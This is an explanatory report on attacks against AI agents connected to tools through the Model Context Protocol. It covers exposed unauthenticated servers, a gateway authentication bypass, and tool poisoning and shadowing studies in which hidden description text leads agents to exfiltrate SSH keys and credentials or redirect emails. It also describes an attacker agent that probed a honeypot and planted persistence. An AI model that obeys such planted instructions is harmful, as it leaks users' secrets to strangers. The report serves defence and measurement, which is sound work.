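# Attacks on AI agents connected to tools: exposed servers, chained tool calls, and instructions hidden in images and sound

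## How an agent uses tools, and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. A tool is any function that some program makes available to the model: a search of a mailbox, a database query, a command that changes a file. A chatbot without tools produces words, and a person has to act on them. An agent's words can send the email or change the file with nobody in between, so anyone who can influence those words gets some of the agent's powers along with them. (There is also a cruder kind of attack, which skips the model and calls the tools directly.)

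Agents today mostly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before that, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pair of AI application and data source. Ten applications and twenty sources could need two hundred connectors, but with a shared protocol they need only thirty pieces of software. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support a month later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had co-founded with OpenAI and Block. By July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software libraries. Automated builds download the same library repeatedly, so the figure doesn't measure the number of agents or users, but it suggests that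 a flaw in the usual way of connecting tools would affect a lot of software.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or a network connection. The application around it does that, in a simple cycle:

1. The application places a list of tools in the model's input, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each.
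2. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a call, which is a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. If the output is a call, the application runs the function, adds the result to the input and runs the model again.
4. If the output is an ordinary answer, the loop ends.

The model's input at any given moment is its context, which contains all the information the model has beyond what it learned in training.

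MCP divides the application's side of this work among three parts. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is a component of the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or look into another server. The host keeps the full history and passes each server only what that server needs.

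This isolation separates the server programs but not their output, which the host combines in the model's context. Text from one server can therefore influence a call to another without the two servers exchanging a message.

A client can connect to a server in two standard ways. With stdio, the client launches the server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over the process's input and output streams. With Streamable HTTP, the server has a web address, and the client sends each message to it as a web request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that the messages mean the same thing either way, but the security risks differ. A stdio server may run with the same privileges as the application that started it. An HTTP server may answer anyone who can reach its address, unless its operator restricts access.

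Until July 2026, a connection opened with a three-message handshake, described in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025). The client sent `initialize` with its protocol version and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed. The current revision drops the handshake and puts the version and capabilities in every request. Clients that want the server's details first can call `server/discover`. In both versions, the server can return a field named `instructions`, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes as natural-language guidance for language models. The documentation of the official C# library for the Model Context Protocol suggests that a client might include this text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the application's developer. The server also reports its own name and version, which the protocol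 does not verify.

Clients find and use tools mainly through two further messages. A client sends `tools/list` to get the server's list of tools, and `tools/call`, with a tool's name and arguments, to run a tool and get the result. Each entry in the list includes a free-text description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines this field as a "human-readable description of functionality", but its most important use is helping the model choose a tool.

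Besides tools, servers can offer resources, which are data that the host can read, such as a document or a database record, and prompts, which are ready-made templates for requests. A server can also request text generated by the client's model, which is called sampling. The specification calls for the user to approve each request. The July 2026 revision deprecates sampling, though it will keep working for at least twelve months.

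### A harmless example

Suppose a developer uses a coding assistant with two servers. One connects over HTTP to the team's public bug tracker and offers a tool named `get_issue`. The other runs over stdio and offers `read_file`, which reads files on the developer's laptop. The developer types: "Summarise bug report 214 and tell me which file is probably to blame."

The host's two clients have each already sent `tools/list`, and the host has put both descriptions in the context. The model reads them together with the request and produces a call to `get_issue` with the number 214. The host may show this call to the developer and wait for approval. The client then sends `tools/call`, and the server fetches the report, which contains a title, a customer's complaint that exported spreadsheets break when a name contains a comma, two comments and a screenshot. The host adds all of it to the context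 and runs the model again. One comment mentions the export module, so the model calls `read_file` on that module's source code. In the returned code, the model finds a line that joins names with commas without putting quotation marks around them, and it writes a three-sentence summary. This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Nothing went wrong here. But many people wrote the text that the model read:

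| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The host's developer |
| Server `instructions`, tool names, descriptions and parameter fields | The author of each server |
| The request to summarise report 214 | The user |
| The two tool calls | The model itself |
| Title and body of the bug report | A customer (on a public tracker, anyone with an account) |
| Comments and screenshot | Whoever chose to comment |
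| Source code of the export module | Everyone who has contributed to that file |
| Error messages, had there been any | The server's author, possibly quoting text from elsewhere |

The user wrote one sentence of this text. They have probably never met most of the other authors and have chosen to trust only a few of them, presumably the host's developer and, if they checked before installing, the servers' developers.

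### Instructions and data in one stream

Programs pass this text to one another in labelled fields, with tool results in one and tool descriptions in another. Software at the host or the model's provider then turns everything into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where the user's message stops and a tool's result starts. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output. But the markers are also tokens, and the model follows them only because of its training. Nothing else in the model stops it from acting on text that it should not treat as an instruction.

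Databases once had a similar problem. A visitor could type part of a database command into a web form, and the database would execute it. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Nobody has an equivalent fix for ordinary language models, because a model has to read a bug report to summarise it, and it processes the report in the same way as its instructions.

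MCP does not supply the missing barrier. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the protocol covers only the exchange of context, and each application decides how to manage what it receives. The November 2025 edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), advises against trusting descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but adds that the protocol cannot enforce such principles. A host can follow this advice by, for example, refusing to install unknown servers. But once the host has put a description in the context, it cannot stop that description from influencing the model.

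The Model Context Protocol specification lets a tool return text, images such as the screenshot in the example, and audio. A model that handles images and audio converts them into numerical representations and processes these in the same sequence as the text. Words written in a picture or spoken in a recording can therefore reach the model the same way typed words do.

Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The indirect form matters more for agents because its victim is the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

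In the example, the customer might have added a paragraph to the bug report that directs AI assistants to open a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The customer has no access to the developer's laptop. The agent does, and the file server would see a perfectly valid request from the developer's own application. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it has legitimate authority, and somebody who lacks that authority tricks it into using it on their behalf. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, apply the term to agents in just this sense. (The Model Context Protocol security guidance also uses it for a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits a user's earlier consent to a login.)

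How much damage the trick can do depends on the agent's tools. The agent in the example can read reports and files but cannot post comments. The planted paragraph could spoil the summary and perhaps get the password file into the context, but the agent would have no obvious way to send the file to the customer. If the developer adds a `post_comment` tool, the agent could post the file's contents in a comment for the customer to read.

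The approval step might catch this. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show a call's inputs before sending it. The developer would then see a request to open a password file and could refuse it. This works when the call looks strange, but a request to read an ordinary configuration file looks the same whether the developer's question or the customer's paragraph prompted it, and the approval box can't show which.

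### Measuring and cataloguing attacks

Researchers usually report how well an injection works as an attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the attack reached the study's goal. Rates from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies may define the goal or a valid run differently. One study may count a success when the model attempts a forbidden call, another only when private data reaches the attacker's address. If 20 of 100 runs crash and the attack works in 20 others, the rate is 25% when crashed runs are excluded and 20% when they are included.

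A low rate is also less comforting than it looks, because attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5% success rate, twenty attempts give about a 64% chance. (Real attempts are rarely independent. Twenty copies of one failed message may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula.)

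Ordinary software flaws are recorded as CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each has an identifier that lets vendors and users refer to the same flaw. GitHub assigns the identifiers for flaws in MCP's official libraries, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. The system works less well for prompt injection than for defects that a new version of a program can repair. No update to `get_issue` could stop customers from writing what they like in a bug report, so the lack of a CVE is weak evidence that a particular combination of tools is safe.

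### Three positions for an attacker

What an attacker needs, and what they can hope to get, depends mostly on where they stand in relation to the agent.

**A stranger who can reach a server over the network** does not need a language model to call its tools. Any program that speaks the protocol can send `tools/list` to an HTTP server and then `tools/call`, and the server will run the tool if it does not check who is calling. Attacks on exposed servers start with this direct access. The specification requires proper access controls, but an operator can leave them out. Yang and colleagues observe that the people who deploy this kind of software are often individuals or small teams with limited security expertise, and that they often expose it directly to untrusted networks. A stdio server is much harder to reach this way because it has no network address of its own.

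**An author of content that the agent will read or perceive** has no connection to any server and may not know which ones the user has installed. This attacker puts instructions in a bug report, web page, file, image or recording and waits for an agent to take them in. The attack works only if the agent encounters the material, the model follows the instructions, and the agent has a tool that can do something useful to the attacker. It can work even when none of the servers involved is malicious or has bugs. The public GitHub issue that led an agent to private repositories is an attack of this type, and so are the attacks with instructions hidden in images and sound. The attack using the chain of flaws in the official Git server is another, although it relied on ordinary software bugs as well as planted text.

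**An author of a server that the user installs** controls more of the context than the other two: the tool descriptions, the `instructions` field and every result. Attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions start from this position, as do servers that turn malicious after the user has approved them. According to the Model Context Protocol project's policy, a malicious server that runs over stdio can already execute any code because the user has launched it, so its author has little need to manipulate the model. But a remote server runs on the attacker's machine and gets no such access to the user's, and a careful user may confine a local server to a restricted environment. In those cases, the text that the server sends to the model may be the attacker's best route to the user's files and to the tools of every other server that the host has connected.

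## How exposed MCP servers are found and what attackers do with them

If an MCP server does not check its callers, a stranger can find out what it can do by sending a `tools/list` request. The protocol's designers wanted models to be able to use tools they had never seen before, so the reply contains everything a newcomer needs, including the name and type of each argument. With an ordinary web server, a stranger has to work this out, usually by trying addresses that might exist and reading the error messages.

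Suppose the list includes a tool named `query_orders`. Its description mentions the production orders database, and its only argument is a text value named `sql`, after the usual language for database queries. Before calling any tool, the stranger already knows that the server can reach the company's orders and that this tool accepts a whole query rather than just an order number. An argument named `url` on another tool would suggest that the server fetches web addresses for any caller, perhaps including addresses inside the company's network.

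Security engineers use "enumeration" to mean finding servers and listing the tools, data sources and prompt templates they offer. Every server replies in the same format, so one program can enumerate thousands of them and rank them by how useful they look.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, describes one server, apparently on somebody's personal laptop, that offered a full command shell and access to the clipboard. Another offered screenshots, mouse control and keyboard input on a Windows machine. But a server's author chooses what to put in its tool list, so the list can be misleading. A server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` advertised production database settings and what looked like a large number of API keys, and Censys concluded that it was probably a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers and record what they do.

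### How many servers are exposed

Censys, a company that scans the public internet, began collecting data on MCP on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses, and 11,379 of those services listed at least one tool. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000, presumably because the scanners were still finding servers that were already online when the scans began.

To estimate what the servers do, Censys matched the names of their tools against patterns. It classified 687 services as system control, which covers running commands and managing processes, and 1,056 as direct database access. About 90 had a tool named `run_command`, `shell_exec` or something similar. The scanner never called a tool, so it is unknown how many of the 687 would have run a stranger's command, since a server can list its tools to anyone but still require a password to use them.

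Censys also reported that 89.4% of the services used protocol version 2025-03-26, which it wrongly called the latest stable version. The maintainers had published newer versions in June and November 2025, and both appear in Censys's own data, with 131 and 88 services respectively. If the 89.4% figure is right, most exposed servers were running a version more than a year old. But the figure may be too high, because in the old handshake a server replies with the version the client proposes if it supports that version. If the scanner proposed 2025-03-26, many newer servers would have replied with it too.

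### No authentication and no OAuth

Two research papers from 2026 measured how many MCP servers check their callers. In one, 40.55% of servers had no authentication, and in the other, 91.8% had no OAuth. Most of the gap exists because a server can have authentication without using OAuth. OAuth is the MCP specification's method for remote servers, and it lets a user log in to a service and grant a program limited access without giving the program a password. An operator can instead protect a server with a static token or an API key, which is a fixed secret that the client sends with each request.

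In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems. They found 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 of these found one mistake. Of the 7,973, 3,233 required no credentials, 2,312 used a static token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

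In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched more widely, using package registries, certificate logs and MCP directories as well as search engines. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in four scans in July 2026 and tested 414 of them by calling tools and sending unexpected input. Of those tested, 380 had no OAuth. Only one scan counted the servers that let a stranger call tools without any credentials, and it found 106 among 464.

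The two papers can be compared on both measures:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
| No OAuth, with or without other credentials | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.55%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |

So Padilla's servers used OAuth less often but were also less often completely open. This is probably due in part to how the servers were sampled. Padilla confirmed a server only if it answered the opening handshake successfully, which excludes any server that requires an OAuth login from the first message. This would raise the 91.8% figure, though it's hard to say by how much. Padilla separates servers without OAuth from servers without any authentication in the notes on the scans, but the paper's discussion calls 91.8% the rate of unauthenticated servers, when the rate it measured was about a quarter of that.

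Neither measure shows how secure the credentials are. Padilla often found static tokens that were predictable or empty. Zhou and colleagues managed to test the OAuth login process on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each.

A count of open servers also doesn't show how much data they expose, since the typical one may be harmless while a few are disastrous. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which its operator had mistakenly put on the internet without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

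The 68 flaws that Padilla considered serious enough to report are more direct evidence, since most of the testing involved live servers. In one case, a document search passed the caller's text unchecked into a database query, and a test input made the response much larger than normal. In another, a tool that fetches web addresses took 11.9 seconds to respond when Padilla pointed it at the internal address where cloud machines get their credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but not that it would have returned credentials, and Padilla did not retrieve any for ethical reasons. One person did all the manual checks, and 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential when the paper came out.

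On 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that run shell commands without authentication. The Censys figure is the same only by coincidence, since it counts services, out of 12,520, rather than tools.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) were gone three days later, but only 9 of the 41 with the most severe ratings (22%) were. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most of the dangerous servers are not short-lived experiments.

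### From background noise to attacks

For a while, attackers took little interest in MCP servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, put three kinds of MCP honeypot online in 2025. One had no authentication, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's machine with an exposed key. Scanners found all of them within days but sent only the generic probes that every machine on the internet receives, with nothing specific to MCP.

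In January 2026 the same company recorded what looked like a more deliberate attempt, 1,245 sessions from a single address on 4 January. The target was Flowise, an application for building agents. GreyNoise Labs' *Weekly OAST (Well-known Out-of-band Interaction Domains) Report* (2026), which the company labels as AI-generated, instead describes the sessions as an attack on MCP servers by command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run a command by placing it in the program's input. To add a stdio server, an application like Flowise needs to know which command launches it. If it accepts that setting from strangers over the web, they can make it run any command they like. The command in this case only contacted an address that the sender was watching, which would reveal the machines that had run it. So this was probably an automated search for vulnerable installations, and not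 yet an attempt to do anything further with them.

Techzine reported that in one investigation of attacks on AI systems, reconnaissance aimed at MCP had grown to 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January.

The clearest record of what strangers do with an open server comes from a honeypot, a decoy server that ran without authentication from May to July 2026. It is also one of the hardest to check, because the short summary OffSeq carries from AlienVault's threat-sharing exchange attributes the work to unnamed "security researchers" and gives few details of the method. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them communicated over MCP, and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked in the decoy's store of secrets 248 times. The number of tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

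If the summary is accurate, only about 4% of the sources that used MCP did any harm. The others may have been researchers or attackers compiling lists of targets for later, and a handshake alone is not enough to tell them apart.

A July observation in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) comes from 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. The host had received valid MCP handshakes from 49 different addresses. The messages followed the protocol and named a real version of it, so the senders were doing more than checking whether a likely address existed. Santander Pelaez takes the spread of addresses as a sign of a broad, distributed scan, which seems right. But Censys and the academic teams find servers by sending the same kind of message, so some of the 49 addresses may have belonged to researchers measuring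 how many servers are exposed.

The operator of NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that appeared in July 2026, put MCP at the top of its list of targets, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). The planned attack was a plain `tools/call` to a tool named `execute_command`, which requires no software flaw. But when XLab, a laboratory at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, examined the exploit traffic the botnet sent, MCP accounted for less than 1% of it. More than half went to Docker and Jenkins, two older and more common kinds of server software. The operator claimed 12,100 exploitable MCP services on the botnet's control panel, but none appeared among the panel's 100 most recent records. There is little sign that the search for open MCP servers had succeeded.

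### Searches for leaked configuration files

An attacker may be able to get into a protected MCP server by finding its credentials. MCP clients use configuration files that list the servers to connect to and often contain the credentials for them. A developer who copies a whole project folder to a public web server may publish these files by accident.

The logs that Santander Pelaez examined contained requests for such files, under the names that Claude, Cursor and other coding assistants use. For some credential files, the scanner checked only whether the file existed, without trying to download it. This saves time for someone who is checking a very large number of hosts and expects to find nothing on most of them. Unlike the handshakes, these requests are hard to explain as a survey of MCP.

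Developers also publish configuration files on GitHub, often on purpose, so that everyone on a team has the same tools. The security company Hush Security analysed about 82,000 of these files. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that 12% of the places where a credential belongs contained the credential itself instead of a reference to a secret stored elsewhere, which is safer. The researchers did not try to log in with the credentials, so some may no longer have worked. GitHub's search covers only part of what is public, and Hush treats its figures as lower bounds.

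A secret deleted from a file can still be read in Git, the system that stores the code, because Git keeps earlier versions. Hush found 243 configurations in which the current file was clean but an older version still held the secret. The owner therefore has to cancel the credential at the service that issued it and get a new one. Help Net Security reports that 80% of the credentials with a known expiry policy never expire by default.

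### The LiteLLM bypass

A gateway is a particularly valuable target because it stores other people's keys. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, passes requests from an organisation's applications to OpenAI, Anthropic or another model provider, and can also connect those applications to MCP servers. An attacker who compromises a gateway may therefore gain access to every provider account and tool behind it.

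Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP gateway that Wiz researchers found and later saw attackers use. The gateway tries to validate the token a client presents to prove its identity. When validation failed, the gateway created an empty user record instead of refusing the request. The empty record contained no restrictions, so even a caller with a one-character token got full access to MCP.

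The fallback existed because the gateway could not validate tokens meant for a service behind it. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* attributes the flaw to logic that could not distinguish these tokens from invalid ones. From the outside, the gateway appeared to have OAuth authentication, so a survey that recorded only the type of authentication could have counted it as protected.

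Wiz's honeypots received requests with one-character tokens. The example Wiz published is a request for a list of available models, which shows attackers testing the bypass but not what they did with the tools. Wiz doesn't say how many attacks or attackers it saw.

The same honeypots recorded a more destructive attack that exploited CVE-2026-42271, a vulnerability in a different part of LiteLLM. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server's settings before saving them, and it tested stdio servers by running whatever launch command the user entered. The January scans of Flowise targeted the same weakness. In LiteLLM, attackers used it to run a program that installed cryptocurrency-mining software and then replied with a valid MCP handshake, so the test appeared to succeed. They also got their results back through MCP, in the description of a tool that did not exist.

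Attackers didn't need a bypass to get into some gateways. Expert Insights reported that Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM installations on the public internet in February 2026 and found that 294 accepted the default master key, including 191 that required no key at all.

### When the attacker is also an agent

Attackers can now have an agent do the enumeration, and MCP suits their agents for the same reason it suits any others. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, described one such case, recorded by a honeypot that imitated an MCP server with tools for running commands and obtaining cloud credentials. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that the intruder requested the tool list and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, correctly used the tool that handed out decoy credentials. The intruder tested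 the credentials within ten seconds. Over 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions without a syntax error, set up scheduled tasks so that it could return, and tried five ways of getting fake data out.

Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that AWS has only "moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous agent. AWS argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, while a fixed script could have matched the speed but not worked out how to call them. The first call is weak evidence, since a script could look for the word "credentials" in a tool's name. The changes of method after each failure are better evidence, especially because the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came just before them.

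In August 2026, another intruder tried to put false tool definitions on a decoy MCP server. The definitions contained hidden instructions for any agent that connected later, including one to send the agent's credentials to an outside address. The intruder never registered the definitions with the server, and no agent loaded them. Computertrends reports that AWS regards the episode as a test. If the attack had worked, a stranger on the network would have gained the same influence over the model that the server's author normally has.

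Both cases come from a year when attacks on AI software grew quickly. AWS counted about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in it in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, a rise of roughly 800%, compared with about 80% for other technologies. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) also reports that the median time between the launch of a new decoy and the first AI exploit to reach it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. These figures also cover model servers and gateways, so they don't show how much of the growth involves MCP servers. An operator who puts a server online and waits a few hours to add a password may be too late.

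### What operators can do

**Operators can keep the server private.** A program that accepts network connections can listen on all of its machine's addresses or only on the loopback address, which other machines can't reach. Loopback or stdio is enough for a server that one person uses on one computer, and a team's server can sit inside a private network. The operator also has to check what forwards traffic to the server. The laptop that Censys found with an open command shell was reachable through Tailscale, which people normally use to build private networks.

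**Servers should authenticate every call**, not just protect the login page or the tool list, because an attacker who can guess a tool's name can try calling it directly. If the check fails or crashes, the server should refuse the request, which LiteLLM did not do. Operators should replace default keys before the server goes online. Padilla would also have MCP's official libraries require authentication for HTTP servers unless a developer deliberately turns it off. This seems sensible to me, since most of the open servers probably belong to people who never decided whether to require authentication.

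AWS advises companies to list MCP servers in the same inventory as their other production systems, according to Infobae, and Wiz recommends that each server have an owner. An inventory updated quarterly will miss many servers if they come and go as fast as they did in Padilla's scans. Regular scans of the company's own addresses from outside would find some of the servers that nobody registered.

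Any MCP handshake sent to a machine with no MCP server is reconnaissance, and Santander Pelaez suggests searching web logs for such requests and blocking their senders. If the machine does run an MCP server, the request might come from a colleague, so the operator needs to know which tools the caller used and with what arguments. Ordinary web logs usually don't record this, so the server has to log it separately. The log search should also cover requests for configuration and credential files that the web server might be serving.

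**Defenders can set decoy credentials.** These have no legitimate use, so an alert that somebody has tried one is almost never a false alarm. The attempt also shows what the thief wanted. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six cloud machines that stole 53 decoy AWS credentials from a group of honeypots over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried the credential on the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. A person reading the alert would be too slow to protect a real credential stolen at the same time, so the response has to be automatic.

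Attackers also watch for decoys. The Hacker News reports that NadMesh treats a target as a honeypot and drops it after ten attempts to install its software return no result. A decoy that never appears to yield anything may therefore stop receiving attacks while the same attacker continues elsewhere in the network.

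## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

The host puts an MCP server's tool descriptions into the model's context, so a user who installs the server lets its author write there directly. In tool poisoning, a form of indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, parameter fields or other metadata. The model then follows them as if they explained how the tool works.

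Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named the attack "tool poisoning". The security company built a server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read certain files first and pass their contents along in an extra argument, supposedly because the tool would not work otherwise. When a user of the coding assistant Cursor asked for a sum, the agent read Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers, and the user's private keys for logging in to remote machines. It sent both to the malicious server along with the two numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the part of the input that contained the keys.

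### How a tool can steer an agent without being called

In a second experiment, the agent had no need to call the malicious tool at all. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that again offered only to add numbers. The attack worked like this:

1. The host fetched both servers' tool lists and put all the descriptions in one context.
2. The description of the adding tool included a false rule about the email tool, which said that every message had to go to a particular address for technical reasons.
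3. The user asked the agent to email somebody.
4. The model had read the false rule together with the email tool's real description, so it filled in the attacker's address as the recipient.
5. The trusted server received a valid call and sent the message to the attacker.

This is called tool shadowing. Once the malicious server has sent its list of tools, it doesn't have to do anything else, so a monitor that watches that server for suspicious behaviour would find none. The attack does require the user to have connected another tool that is useful to the attacker, who has to guess which one. This isn't hard, because many people connect their agents to email or files.

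A malicious server can also imitate a trusted tool. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the host has to choose which one to call. If it chooses the attacker's, the attacker receives the data meant for the real tool, such as the full text of an email, and can return any answer. The attacker can also copy only the description and use a new name, in the hope that the model will call the fake tool by mistake.

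### The first large measurement

Invariant Labs had shown that the attack could work on a popular application, but not how often it would work on different models. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this using 353 real tools from 45 public servers. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the call it produced. They counted the attack as successful if the model followed the poisoned description's instructions for calling a legitimate tool.

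The most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini, did so in 72.8% of valid runs, and the average across 20 model settings was 36.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the numbers in its table add up to 1,497.) Attacks that changed one argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. The average was 26.7% for attacks that had to make the agent use an unrelated tool when the user hadn't asked for anything the poisoned tool claimed to do. This makes sense, since a model would normally call the email tool after a request to send an email.

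Instructions that work in a tool's result don't necessarily work in its description. Wang and colleagues moved malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in tool results, into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8b, these instructions succeeded in at most 0.1% of runs, while instructions written specifically for descriptions succeeded in 14% with the model's reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. A description has to make clear when its instruction applies because it is one of many that have been in the context from the start, whereas a result reaches the model just as it is deciding what to do next.

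Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicit refusal, at less than 3%. Wang and colleagues also concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their clearest evidence is that turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate for every size of Qwen3 they tested, for example from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

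### What happens when the calls are carried out

MCPTox measured what models tried to do, but not whether any data would have left the user's machine. It also did not establish whether the software between the server and the model could help prevent attacks. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that connects to MCP servers, passes their tool descriptions to the model and carries out the calls. A framework could in principle check the descriptions before passing them on.

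Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested both in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop. They ran 18 models through 11 frameworks and, for comparison, directly through OpenAI's programming interface, which they count as a twelfth framework. They tested each combination on the same 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. In 26 scenarios, the attack was in a tool's description. The rest used other routes, such as parameter fields and tool results.

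In every run the agent had access to a folder with a planted secret. It was connected to a legitimate server with five tools, for handling files and sending web requests, and to a malicious server with the poisoned tool. The user's request was harmless. Two independent checks then looked for signs of a successful attack:

- **An attempted call.** The first check searched the tool calls that the agent had sent for the attacker's address or the secret, and also counted attempts to read the planted file.
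- **Network contact.** The second searched the logs of a separate web server, which played the part of the attacker's machine, for requests that arrived during the run.

A run counted as a success if either check found something. After excluding 505 runs that crashed or that the framework could not support, Shaikh and Montaruli found 2,113 successes in 9,215 runs, or 22.9%. They read 1,259 transcripts by hand to validate the checks. Repeating the whole experiment gave almost the same overall rate, and 93.5% of the individual results were identical.

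The successes differ a lot in how much harm they prove:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% |
| A request reached that server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent sent a call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Shaikh and Montaruli verified that the secret got out in only 2.8% of all valid runs, but the design of their experiment kept this number down. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent sent its call to a dummy tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a canned answer without contacting the web server. A real attacker would already have had the contents of the call. The researchers don't report how many of these calls contained the secret, so the true share of successful thefts could be much higher than 12.1%. But in 290 of the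 runs the agent only read the planted file, which is not a theft unless it then sends the contents somewhere.

### Why 22.9% and 72.8% are not comparable

MCPTox's 72.8% is the rate for the worst model it tested, while the 22.9% is an average over all models and frameworks, so comparing the two overstates progress. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest comparing the 72.8% with the rate for their own worst model, 49.7%. The two studies' averages, 36.5% and 22.9%, are also closer together.

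Even these pairs measure different things, because the two studies used different models and attacks and had opposite rules for calls to the malicious server's own tools. MCPTox counted a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack because it wasn't stealthy. The newer study counted such calls as successes, and they account for about half of the total. Under MCPTox's rule, the 22.9% would probably have been much lower.

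### Why most frameworks made no difference

Nine of the twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the OpenAI interface with no framework, at 25.3%, so the other eight were about as vulnerable as using no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' source code and found that this was because every framework copied the tool description into the model's context without checking it.

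A statistical test found no more variation among the nine configurations than chance would produce (p = 0.91). The test assumes independent observations, but these runs all used the same models and scenarios, so Shaikh and Montaruli treat the result only as a description of the data. The averages also hide differences for particular models. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the same nine configurations, so the framework may still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

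Three frameworks stood apart, none of them because it had a defence against poisoned descriptions.

**Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to start if two servers offer tools with the same name. Fourteen of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name, so 250 runs never started. The researchers counted these runs as resisted, although no model had seen the attack. Without them, the rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, in the middle of the main group.

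**AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing calls that the poisoned descriptions asked for, and no request from it reached the attacker's web server. The model still produced the malicious calls, so a change in how AG2 executes them could remove the protection. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents completed ordinary tasks without an attack, so it is hard to know whether AG2 blocked harmful calls specifically or just had trouble with this kind of call.

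**smolagents (34.4%)** shows tools to the model as Python code, and the model writes code to use them. Shaikh and Montaruli think this gets around safety training that used the more common structured format. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### Why the models differed so much

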